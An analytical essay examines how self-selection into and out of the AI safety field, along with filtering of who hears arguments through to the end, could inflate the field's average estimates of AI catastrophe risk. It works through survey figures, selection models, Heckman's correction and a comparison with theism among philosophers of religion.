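# Selection, attrition and evaporative cooling in the AI safety field's risk beliefs

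## Three ways a group's average risk estimate can change

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and on internet forums devoted to rationality, and it reached the newspapers in 2023, after the release of the language model GPT-4. The AI safety field consists of people whose main work is reducing catastrophic risk from AI, in research, policy or advocacy. They tend to give higher figures than other experts, often several times higher.

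The gap may exist because people in the field have studied the arguments more closely and are right. They may also have persuaded each other that the risk is high, or have careers that depend on that belief. But part of the gap could arise without anyone reasoning badly, because people who already think the risk is high are more likely to enter the field (entry selection), and people who come to think it is lower are more likely to leave (differential exit, or attrition). When a group's moderates leave, the remaining members are more extreme on average than the group was before, which is usually called evaporative cooling.

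In September 2026, many more people began asking how much to trust these estimates. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, described an online panic among people who had not known that researchers make such estimates. How much weight an outsider should give an estimate like Hubinger's depends partly on how the people who make such estimates came to be in the field.

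### What the number covers, and whose it is

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a critical essay by Shendruk (2026), takes it to mean only extinction, while the fears that Axios lists under the word range from people using AI to make weapons to systems escaping human control. The time frame also varies. Shendruk quotes Hubinger writing about the next decade, then a few lines later changes this to 2030. Anyone quoting the p(doom) of Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, has to choose between two estimates from 2023. He gave about 50% to humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% to an AI takeover.

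Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The second added a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5% and the mean 14.4%. The third asked about the same outcome arising from human inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

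That last result is odd, because extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet the people asked the narrower question gave higher answers on average. With 661 and 1,321 respondents, the difference between the two means is more than twice its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a difference of a few points between two surveys with different wordings is weak evidence that the people surveyed differ.

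The boundary of the field is also loose. When Grace and colleagues asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority, they defined it as any AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising risks, and in one version their examples included work on bias in AI models. Many people who work on bias have no particular interest in extinction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) let 111 respondents describe their own jobs. About 9%, or roughly ten people, chose AI safety, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The two definitions would produce different lists of people, and a survey of conference guests produces yet another.

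### Current estimates side by side

The most recent figures from near the centre of the field come from such a guest list. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the wider study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). In February 2026 its organisers surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The median estimate was 25% and the mean 34%. Even within this group, estimates varied widely, from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50% and nine people at 70% or above. Some readers disputed who had been invited.

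A broader set of experts takes part in LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project to collect forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions). Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

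| Group | Outcome in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, February 2026 (59 people) | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with no cause named | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI authors, autumn 2023 (1,321 people), Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from future AI advances, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | Median 2% |
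| LEAP experts, mid-2026, Forecasting Research Institute | The same catastrophe, if progress is rapid | Median 10% |

These are different questions, so subtracting one answer from another gives a number without much meaning. The Summit question does not mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended civilisation would count, and one respondent mentioned nuclear war. The 25% is therefore an estimate of total risk, which includes p(doom) and, for this audience, presumably consists mostly of it. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% and thought that losing power would not necessarily make the future bad, while another counted only futures in which few or no human values survive.

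The LEAP threshold is easier to reach than extinction in that nine-tenths of humanity could survive the event. But the deaths have to fall within five years, and a permanent takeover by AI systems that killed no one would not count. The two LEAP figures are also each conditional on a scenario. To combine them into one unconditional number, a forecaster would have to estimate how likely each kind of progress is.

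The AI authors' figure also dates from the months after GPT-4, and researchers may have changed their minds during the three years of fast progress since then. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares the estimates of 241 language models with those of human researchers, still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark in November 2026.

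Groups still differ when they all answer the same question, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project in which one group of domain experts gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and a group made up mainly of superforecasters gave 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160. But the institute had picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the result doesn't show what typical experts believe. A 2022 forecasting tournament is somewhat better evidence. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the tournament's median estimate for extinction by the end of the century was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, a ratio of about eight.

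Field's survey compares safety researchers with others working in AI. Field asked respondents how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The survey included so few safety researchers that their exact average is not very reliable, but the difference is about two points on a scale with a four-point range.

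High estimates are also easy to find among people who do no safety work. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience of a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used the first wording put to the AI authors, but also told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the AI authors. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference partly to self-selection, since the audience had chosen to attend a talk about that book. The added instruction, the answer bands and the gap of more than two years between the surveys will have contributed too, but the size of each effect is unknown.

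### The three terms

Selection can also change a group's average over time, and here the arithmetic is exact. Take a group at two dates. At the first date, let x be the share of members who will have left by the second, L their mean estimate, and S1 the mean estimate of those who will stay. The group's mean is then

M1 = (1 − x)S1 + xL.

At the second date, let e be the share of members who have joined in the meantime, N their mean, and S2 the new mean of the people who stayed. Now the group's mean is

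M2 = (1 − e)S2 + eN.

Subtracting the first line from the second and collecting terms gives

M2 − M1 = (S2 − S1) + e(N − S2) + x(S1 − L).

The first term is the change in the estimates of people who stayed. The second is entry, which raises the mean when newcomers are more worried than the people who stayed. The third is exit, which raises the mean when the people who left were less worried than those who stayed, and lowers it when the most worried members leave. This decomposition is an identity that holds for any group and any two dates, so only the size of each term is open to dispute.

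Suppose an organisation has 350 people. Seventy of them leave (x = 0.2), and their mean p(doom) is 10% (L). The other 280 stay and do not change their minds, so their mean is 20% both before and after (S1 = S2). Then 120 people join with a mean of 26% (N), making up 30% of the new total of 400 (e = 0.3). Changed minds contribute nothing, entry contributes 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points and exit contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The organisation's mean rises 3.8 points, from 18% to 21.8%, though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who saw only the two averages might well conclude that the staff had found new reasons to worry.

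The first term counts changes of mind only among people who are still in the group at the end. Suppose all 350 members begin at 20%, 70 of them lower their estimate to 5% and leave before the second survey, and nobody joins. Both surveys then show 20%. Every term is zero, including the exit term, because the leavers' estimate at the first survey was the same as everyone else's. If those 70 had stayed, the mean would have fallen to 17%. A survey taken after they changed their minds but before they left would have shown that drop, and the next would have shown a return to 20% through exit alone. The average can therefore stay steady while many people lower their estimates and leave, and how much of this shows up depends on how often the group is surveyed.

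The identity also holds only for means, whereas most headline figures in this area are medians. Take five people with estimates of 5%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is 22%. If one of the two people at 5% leaves, the median doubles to 20%, while the mean rises by 4.25 points. With some other sets of estimates, the median would not have changed. In small groups, the change in the median can have little to do with how far apart the leavers' and stayers' estimates were.

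To separate the terms, a researcher has to follow individuals. Kestin and Soares did this over a single evening. They collected 129 answers before the event and 113 after it, and based their main analysis on the 89 people who answered both times. Nobody enters or leaves a matched group, so the second and third terms are zero, and the rise in the mean from 50.5% to 56.9% is all within-person change. They acknowledge that some of it may be social pressure after an hour spent on the case for worry. Comparing all the answers from before with all those from after would have mixed this change with a lot of turnover, since 31% of the people who answered before the event did not answer again, and 21% of those who answered after it had not answered before.

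Most surveys of AI researchers don't follow the same people over time. Grace and colleagues drew fresh samples in 2022 and 2023, a design called a repeated cross-section. The mean answer to the first wording of the extinction question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. On a separate question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. These averages don't show whether any individual changed their estimate, and the 2023 sample drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022. Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, though checks found no large response bias.

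The same difficulty affects newer signs of worry. In 2023 about 35% of the AI authors said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Some researchers very likely changed their minds in those three years. But the questions differ, and the respondents very likely do too, so the two percentages cannot show how much of the increase is due to persuasion.

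### Selection and motivated reasoning

Selection can change a group's average estimate without bad faith or motivated reasoning, in which a person wants a conclusion, for the sake of money, standing or comfort, and handles the evidence so as to reach it. All 400 people in the organisation above could have weighed the evidence with perfect care, and its mean would still have risen by 3.8 points. Selection also leaves open whether the belief is correct. People who joined campaigns against smoking in the 1950s were presumably more likely than their neighbours to think already that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and they were right. But selection does make the number of people who hold a belief weaker evidence for it. If a group mostly attracts people who think the risk is high, an outsider learns little from finding that most of its members think so, and has to look at their arguments instead.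 The same applies to the AI researchers on the other side of the comparison because, as Kestin and Soares point out, people who choose a career in building AI may be inclined towards low estimates from the start.

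## How self-selection shifts an expert community's average

Even a mild tendency for worried people to join can open a wide gap between a field and everyone else. The arithmetic is easier in log-odds than in percentages. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A p(doom) of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 12% is about −2, 5% about −3 and 1% about −4.6. The log-odds scale puts more distance between probabilities near zero, where going from 1% to 5% is a large change of opinion despite being only four percentage points. Log-odds also make it simple to add evidence. By Bayes' rule, a finding five times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one multiplies anyone's odds by five, which adds 1.6 to their log-odds wherever they started.

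In a hypothetical population of people who could work on AI safety, the log-odds they assign to catastrophe follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Their median p(doom) is about 5%, half put the probability between 2% and 12%, and about 2% think catastrophe is more likely than not.

### Two rules for joining

In a hard-threshold model, everyone whose p(doom) is above a certain level joins, and nobody else does. If that level is 10%, the threshold in log-odds is −2.2, about half a standard deviation above the population mean, so about 30% of the population qualifies. The median member then has 15% of the whole population above them, which puts their log-odds at −1.43 and their p(doom) at 19%.

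In a graded model anyone may join, but each extra unit of log-odds doubles the chance. Someone at 50% is eight times as likely to join as someone at 5%. To get the distribution among members, multiply the population's bell curve by 2 to the power L, where L is a person's log-odds, μ the population mean and σ the standard deviation:

exp(−(L − μ)²/2σ²) × exp(L ln 2) ∝ exp(−(L − μ − σ² ln 2)²/2σ²).

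The right-hand side is the same bell curve, moved up by σ² ln 2 and no narrower than before. Here the shift is 2.25 × 0.693 = 1.56, so the median member has log-odds of −1.44, which is again 19%. (The rule only makes sense while joining is fairly rare, since a chance that keeps doubling would eventually pass 100%.)

| | Whole population | Members, hard threshold | Members, graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
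| Median p(doom) | 5% | 19% | 19% |
| Standard deviation of log-odds | 1.5 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| Middle half | 2% to 12% | 14% to 30% | 8% to 39% |
| Share below 10% | 70% | None | 31% |
| Share above 50% | 2% | 8% | 17% |

The two models produce similar medians but different distributions. A hard threshold sets a minimum estimate and cuts the spread to about half, whereas the graded rule leaves many members with low estimates and puts more than twice as many above 50% as the threshold does. Real groups look closer to the graded version. Answers at the 2026 Summit, for instance, ran from 5% to 95%, which is hard to reconcile with a strict minimum of 10%, although even with a real threshold, some members' estimates could fall below it after they joined.

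The two rules agree at 19% only because of the numbers chosen. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.5, the hard threshold gives a median of 25% and the graded rule gives 44%, because the graded shift grows with the variance. This difference matters in practice because the true spread is probably wider than 1.5. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed had the same median p(doom) as the model population, but their mean was 16.2%, compared with about 10% in the model.

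The graded model has a free parameter that can be set to reproduce any median, so matching a real survey doesn't confirm it. Changing the doubling to a factor of 2.3, for example, moves the median to 25%, the Summit's figure. A pure persuasion explanation would fit equally well. Suppose that joining has nothing to do with belief, and that everyone who joins then meets arguments that multiply their odds by 4.8. This raises every member's log-odds by 1.56 and produces exactly the graded model's curve, with the same median, spread and share of members below 10%. A survey of members at a single date could not distinguish the two explanations, however many people answered it.

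### What an outsider can infer from the members' average

How much the members' average reveals about AI depends on why people's risk estimates differed. If the differences were a matter of temperament, so that gloomy people gave high estimates and also liked the work, the average carries no information about AI. If people differed because each had noticed or worked out something that others hadn't, the members do have evidence, but their average is still too high because the people whose evidence pointed the other way are not members.

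The models can show how much information about the evidence survives self-selection. Suppose all the evidence together supports a figure of 5%, and individual readings of it scatter around 5% as in the population above. Under either rule, the members' median is 19%. If the evidence instead supports 12%, which is one unit higher in log-odds, and the scatter is the same, the members' median under the graded rule also rises by one unit, to 39%. In both cases, an outsider who knew how strongly belief affects joining could subtract 1.56 from the log-odds of the members' median and recover the figure the evidence supports.

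Under the hard threshold, the share of the population that joins rises from 30% to 55%, but the members' median rises only from 19% to 25%, a difference that a change in question wording could easily produce. With a sharp filter, the members' opinions are therefore less informative than the number of people who looked at the question and stayed out.

Correcting for self-selection requires counting the people who investigated the risk and found nothing worrying. Suppose that people who investigate AI risk find a particular worrying sign 40% of the time if the risk is really high and 20% of the time if it is low, and that everyone who finds it joins the field. An outsider meets ten members, who all report the sign. Each report favours high risk by two to one, so ten independent reports seem to favour it by 1,024 to 1. But each person who looked and found nothing multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.8,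 or three quarters. With 15 such people, the combined evidence favours high risk by about 14 to 1, and with 40 it favours low risk by about 97 to 1, even though the outsider hears the same ten reports in both cases.

The real odds would be much closer to even, because safety researchers mostly read the same papers, so their evidence is far from independent. The larger obstacle is that nobody keeps a record of people who considered the arguments and returned to their previous work.

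### Heckman's correction

The usual remedy for a skewed sample is to reweight it. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, did this with a 2020 survey of academic philosophers. They invited 7,685 people, and 1,785 completed it. Among respondents, the proportion of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology was about one and a half times that in the profession, and the proportion of women was about three quarters of that in the profession, so they weighted the answers to match the real proportions. Few results changed much. The share of theists, for example, went from 18.8% to 19.1%. But reweighting can only correct for traits that researchers can observe in the people who didn't respond, and Bourget and Chalmers think other imbalances probably remained. Reweighting can't correct for selection on belief itself, because the beliefs of the missing people are unknown.

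In the 1970s the economist James Heckman devised a method for hidden filters. The standard example is women's wages: an economist observes wages only for women who have jobs, and women who could earn little may be more likely to stay out of work. With p(doom) in place of wages, the model has one equation for joining and another for belief. A person joins the field if

Zγ + u > 0,

where Z lists visible traits that affect joining, γ holds their weights, and u is everything else about the person that matters. The log-odds that the person would give as a member are

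L = Xβ + ε,

where X lists visible traits that affect belief and ε is again the unseen remainder. If u and ε have a positive correlation ρ, people who join for unseen reasons also tend to have high estimates. Assuming normal distributions, the average among members with given traits is

Xβ + ρσλ(Zγ),

where σ is now the standard deviation of ε. The function λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is the standard normal density divided by the cumulative probability. It is large for people whose visible traits made them unlikely to join, and close to zero for people who were almost certain to. The researcher first estimates γ from data on joiners and on people who stayed out, then computes λ for each member, and finally regresses the members' log-odds on X and λ together. The Xβ part is the average that the whole population would give if everyone had joined.

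The method's main weakness is that Xβ and λ are hard to tell apart. If the same traits appear in X and Z, λ is just a nonlinear function of variables already in the regression, and it is nearly linear over much of its range. The estimate then depends on the assumption that the distributions are exactly normal, which nobody has much reason to believe. To avoid this, the researcher needs a variable that affects whether people join but not what they believe.

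A relocation grant given to a random half of the people who ask about jobs in the field could show how much self-selection raises the average. Suppose 60% of those with the grant join and 30% of those without it, that the most worried people join in both cases, and that log-odds follow the distribution used above. Members with the grant then average −2.0, or 12%, and members without it average −1.3, or 22%. The average falls as a larger share of people join, and a researcher can extrapolate to the average if everybody joined, which is −3, or 5%. If members from both groups averaged 19%, the high figure would have to come from something else, such as what people learn after they join.

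Few variables affect whether someone joins the field without also affecting their beliefs about risk. Living in Berkeley, for example, makes it easier to get a job in AI safety, but it also affects belief directly because it brings friends who worry about AI. A survey that finds its respondents through their jobs or a guest list usually has no record of who considered safety work and turned it down, so researchers can't even estimate the equation for who joins.

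### The comparison groups have filters too

Defenders of the field's estimates reply that selection also lowers the estimates of the group outside the field. A forecaster who comes to think that AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason to stop forecasting elections and go into AI safety, which leaves behind the forecasters who were not convinced. In the hard-threshold model, the 70% who stay out have a median of 2.7%. The field's 19% is about four times the median of the original population but seven times the median of those who stay out, so comparing members with non-members counts the same selection effect twice.

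The size of this effect depends on how many people leave relative to the size of the group. Superforecasters are a small enough group that a few dozen departures could change their average. Machine learning is so much larger than AI safety that people leaving for AI safety can hardly have affected its average. Any filter there has to act through the choice of career, which is the kind Kestin and Soares had in mind. If each additional unit of log-odds in a person's risk estimate halves their chance of going into machine learning, the graded model runs in reverse and the median falls from 5% to 1%. The same population could therefore supply one profession with a median of 1% and another with a median of 19%, even if no one in either had learned anything or changed their mind.

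It is less clear which way self-selection shifts the average in machine learning. People who think AI will be enormously powerful have reason both to fear it and to want to work on it, so AI companies may attract people with high risk estimates as well as people with low ones. Superforecasters are selected for accuracy on questions that resolve fairly soon, where a habit of expecting little change usually helps. The two sides disagree partly about whether that habit helps with an unprecedented technology.

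The filters on the two sides don't necessarily cancel. Both sides are selected, but that is true of nearly any two professions, and it would sound just as plausible if the gap ran the other way. Correcting the estimate requires measuring how strong each filter is. The general public comes closest to an unfiltered group, but most of the public has never looked into the question.

### Philosophy of religion

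Philosophers have had a similar debate about God, with better data. Specialists in the philosophy of religion study the arguments for and against God's existence more closely than other philosophers do. In the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers found that 78% of them endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Only one other question among the survey's 100 divided specialists from non-specialists as much. It asked what explains why the universe's physical constants permit life, and 74% of specialists chose design, compared with 13% of others.

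The 78% excludes agnostics and people who rejected the choice. Including them lowers the figure to 69.5%, according to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay on the blog Reflections on What Matters. Bourget and Chalmers' earlier survey, from 2009, had only 47 specialists in philosophy of religion, but the correlation between that specialty and theism (0.35) was the strongest between any specialty and any view.

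When the 2009 results came out, the blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) set out two readings. Atheists would say that people who already believed had entered the specialty in large numbers, while theists could reply that the philosophers who understood the arguments best had found them convincing. The dispute resumed after a survey by the philosopher Helen De Cruz. Exapologist's *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (2012) describes philosophers debating whether non-experts should defer to the theist majority, and gives self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias as the main objection to deferring. Bourget and Chalmers take no side, since their figures don't show whether belief leads to specialisation or the reverse.

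In a later study, *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked philosophers of religion about their own histories. De Cruz recruited them through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and analysed answers from 139, of whom 61% were theists. Asked why they had chosen the subject, 44% mentioned a religious upbringing or identity, 33% a philosophical interest, and only 7% a wish to defend or spread their faith. Seventeen had gone from belief to unbelief, often as undergraduates who had just encountered the philosophical objections, and 13 had gone the other way.

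For the 118 people who now call themselves theists, atheists or agnostics, De Cruz's counts are detailed enough to reconstruct where they began.

| Earlier belief | Now theist | Now atheist or agnostic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Non-believer | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 33 | 118 |

The group had 86 believers at the start and has 85 theists now, so the changes of mind almost exactly cancel. Entry selection would produce this pattern.

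But persuasion may have done more than that suggests. In De Cruz's table, 14% of the philosophers of religion who started as believers lost their belief, while 34% of those who started as non-believers gained it. If philosophers of religion had started with the 17% share of theists found among other philosophers, and had then switched at these rates, about 43% of them would now be theists. De Cruz groups people by their current belief instead, and points out that former believers make up a much larger share of the atheists and agnostics (12 of 33) than former non-believers do of the theists (11 of 85), which makes philosophy seem to weaken faith.

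That 43% probably overstates the effect of studying the arguments. It rests on 11 converts, and De Cruz asked about changes over a whole lifetime, so some of them may have found religion first and taken up the subject because of it. Non-believers who choose a career studying God may also be unusually open to being convinced. The sample may undercount losses of faith too, since it would miss anyone who stopped believing and then moved to another branch of philosophy. On balance, the theist majority seems to come mainly from who enters the field. Persuasion may also contribute, but the data don't show how much.

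De Cruz argues that self-selection alone gives an individual philosopher no compelling reason to revise a belief. Learning that upbringing led many colleagues, and perhaps oneself, into the field does not show a Christian philosopher that Christians reason badly about God. This seems right for someone who has worked through the arguments and can go back to them, but not for an outsider who is relying on how many experts hold the belief. De Cruz does warn that specialists surrounded by people who agree with them may overestimate how widely other philosophers share their views.

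Reflections on What Matters applies the same argument to the rest of the profession. It argues that believers are less likely to take up philosophy or stay in it, because students commonly expect the field to be hostile to religion, and that the atheist majority among philosophers in general is no more neutral than the theist majority among the specialists. The essay offers no measurements, but Bourget and Chalmers provide some relevant ones. In comparable departments, the share of theists fell from 14.6% in 2009 to 12.5% in 2020. Among people who answered both surveys, it rose slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%. The fall therefore had little to do with philosophers losing their faith between the two dates, and more to do with turnover in the departments or differences in who chose to answer.

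## Who hears the arguments out

Theist philosophers can say that the people who know the arguments for God best find them convincing, and AI safety researchers sometimes say the same about the arguments for catastrophe. This can be true and still be weak evidence for the conclusion. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the pseudonymous writer Noosphere89 (2025) quotes a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which most people who hear a whole case believe it, although most people would reject it if everyone heard all of it.

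In Trammell's model, someone comes across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, and hears a first round of arguments. The arguments' apparent strength is their true strength plus a random error that averages zero. If the arguments seem too weak, the person drops out. Otherwise the person explains their remaining objections, an advocate replies with a second round of arguments, and the process repeats.

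### Five rounds

With 1,000 people and five rounds, each of which convinces 60% of those who hear it, the numbers are as follows.

| Round | Hear it | Accept it | Drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 3 | 360 | 216 | 144 |
| 4 | 216 | 130 | 86 |
| 5 | 130 | 78 | 52 |

About 130 people hear all five rounds and 78 of them believe, so the believers can truthfully say that 60% of those who have studied the full case agree with them. But if all 1,000 people had to listen to the end, still only 78 would accept all five rounds (0.6⁵ is 0.078).

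The model also explains why believers tend to find each sceptic's objection weak. Trammell considers a case made of a long chain of steps, each plausible by itself. Of the 922 sceptics, 870 leave during the first four rounds. Each of them has an objection that 60% of the people who heard that step don't share, and that all 130 people who reach the fifth round have already dismissed. Most of the people who think a first-round sceptic is wrong are sceptics too, because 522 of the 600 people who accept the first step drop out later over something else. An advocate who debates sceptics one at a time could therefore win every debate in the eyes of people who know the material, even though most people reject the chain as a whole.

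Raemon, commenting on Noosphere89's post, describes a similar experience. Raemon was at first wary of a complicated argument from clever people, but became more convinced over four years, partly because the critics Raemon read, including one called Hanson, didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 replies that bad criticism is some evidence for the arguments, but that the filter limits how much anyone can learn from it. In the model, critics who left early will answer the full case badly whether or not it is correct, because they haven't heard most of it. Raemon has since found critics who engage with most of the main points, and still thinks AI is extremely risky.

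A poor opening argument makes informed critics even scarcer. If the first round convinces only 20% of people and the others still convince 60%, 43 people reach the last round. Of those, 17 reject it, down from 52 in the earlier example. 1a3orn, another writer Noosphere89 quotes, compares this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible story drives away doubters early so the swindler doesn't have to deal with them later. 1a3orn adds that a movement can end up with this structure whatever its members intend.

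### Where the model is too simple

The filter works the same way for true claims. If each round convinces 90% of hearers, perhaps because the claim is true and the evidence is good, 656 people hear everything and 590 believe. The share of believers rises from 60% to 90% among those who finish, and from 8% to 59% among those who started. The second figure is a much better way to tell a good case from a weak one, but calculating it requires a count of the people who started.

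The result also depends on whether the conclusion requires accepting all five rounds or just one. If any one is enough, 990 of the 1,000 people would accept the conclusion after hearing all five, and early dropouts make the group of believers smaller than it would be if everyone stayed. The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, leans towards treating AI risk as something that requires several things all to happen. Defenders of high estimates answer that there are many separate ways for things to go wrong. Real arguments about AI contain both kinds of reasoning, so neither 78 nor 990 is a forecast of how many people would accept the conclusion after a full hearing.

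The rounds are also not independent, because people differ in how receptive they are. Suppose half of the 1,000 have a 90% chance of accepting each round and the other half have a 30% chance. The first round again convinces 60%, but most of those who stay are from the receptive half, so the acceptance rate rises to 75% in the second round and 89% in the fifth. Later arguments seem better than earlier ones, although they are no stronger. At the end, 332 people have heard all five arguments and 296 of them believe.

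This version answers an objection from a commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, who points out that under the simple model one more good counterargument should convert many of the remaining believers. Real believers in minority positions are usually harder to move. If the rounds are independent, 40% of the remaining believers would drop out in a sixth round, compared with only 10% if there are two kinds of people. The commenter thinks systematic biases make some people prone to flawed beliefs. Such biases would make them receptive, but so would background knowledge that makes a sound argument easier to follow.

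Interviews with AI researchers give a rough idea of real acceptance rates. For the *Interviews* project, Vael Gates spoke to 97 researchers in early 2022, 92 of them picked at random from submissions to two large machine-learning conferences. Gates put two arguments to them, first that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and second that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Of those who responded, 55 out of 95 accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation and 55 out of 91 accepted the second, or about 60% each time. If the two answers were independent, about 35% of people would accept both. Among the 68 academics, 44% accepted both, which suggests that people who accept one argument are more likely to accept the other, though with a sample that small the difference could be chance.

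### Which arguments there are to hear

Sempere, who put the chance of doom at around 10%, thinks that selection also affects which arguments people discover and pass on. A small and clever community has spent years producing arguments that AI is very dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into looking for arguments against. Someone who hears the case and thinks the chance of doom is below one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend years as a dissident. Their objections then remain first reactions, which the field can easily answer. Sempere quotes a fellow forecaster who compared this to Christianity, where full-time defenders of the faith far outnumber full-time opponents and so have an answer to most common objections. The forecaster added that defenders of evolution, who were right, had built up a similar stock of replies to creationists.

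How much this matters depends on how thorough the search has been. Suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side, and a side that puts in effort E finds 20(1 − e⁻ᴱ) of them, so each one is harder to find than the last. If the worried side has put in an effort of 1 and the other side 0.1, they have found about 13 and 2. If the efforts are 20 and 2, still a ratio of ten to one, the worried side has found all 20 and the other side about 17. Defenders of high estimates argue that the debate is now closer to the second case, after decades of discussion, and that anyone can look up the main arguments on both sides. They also point out that machine-learning researchers, a much larger group, have a strong incentive to argue that their work is safe. But most of those researchers spend little time on the question, and the arguments they produce for an editorial or a conversation at work are unlikely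 to match those someone could find by working on it full time. Some of the search also had to start again when the technology changed. Sempere doubts that all the arguments about earlier ideas of AI apply to deep learning, the method behind current systems.

The choice of arguments strongly affects people who are new to the subject. In a casual AI Impacts survey of the American public, arguments for AI risk moved opinion one way when presented alone and the opposite way when counterarguments were added. The survey's author considered adding a response to each counterargument, which might reverse the effect again or mostly cancel out the counterargument. If opinion depends this much on which side people heard last, those who stop listening at different points will hold different views for that reason alone.

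### Do people worry because they know the arguments?

Someone who thinks the arguments are good would expect people who know them to worry more, and Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found this pattern. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and fellows of the Cambridge programme where Field was working. About 10% replied. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

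One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, though few respondents knew it well or fairly well. Of those who did, 15%, or about four people, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

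Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they don't know the research, and that explaining the basic concepts better would help. But Trammell's filter would produce the same pattern even if learning the concepts had no effect on anyone. In the five-round example, believers have heard five rounds and sceptics an average of 2.1, because the sceptics stopped when they were unconvinced. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports an older experiment with the blog's readers, which found a stronger correlation of 0.47 between knowing little about AI and thinking it less important. Its explanation was that people probably study the subject because they think it matters.

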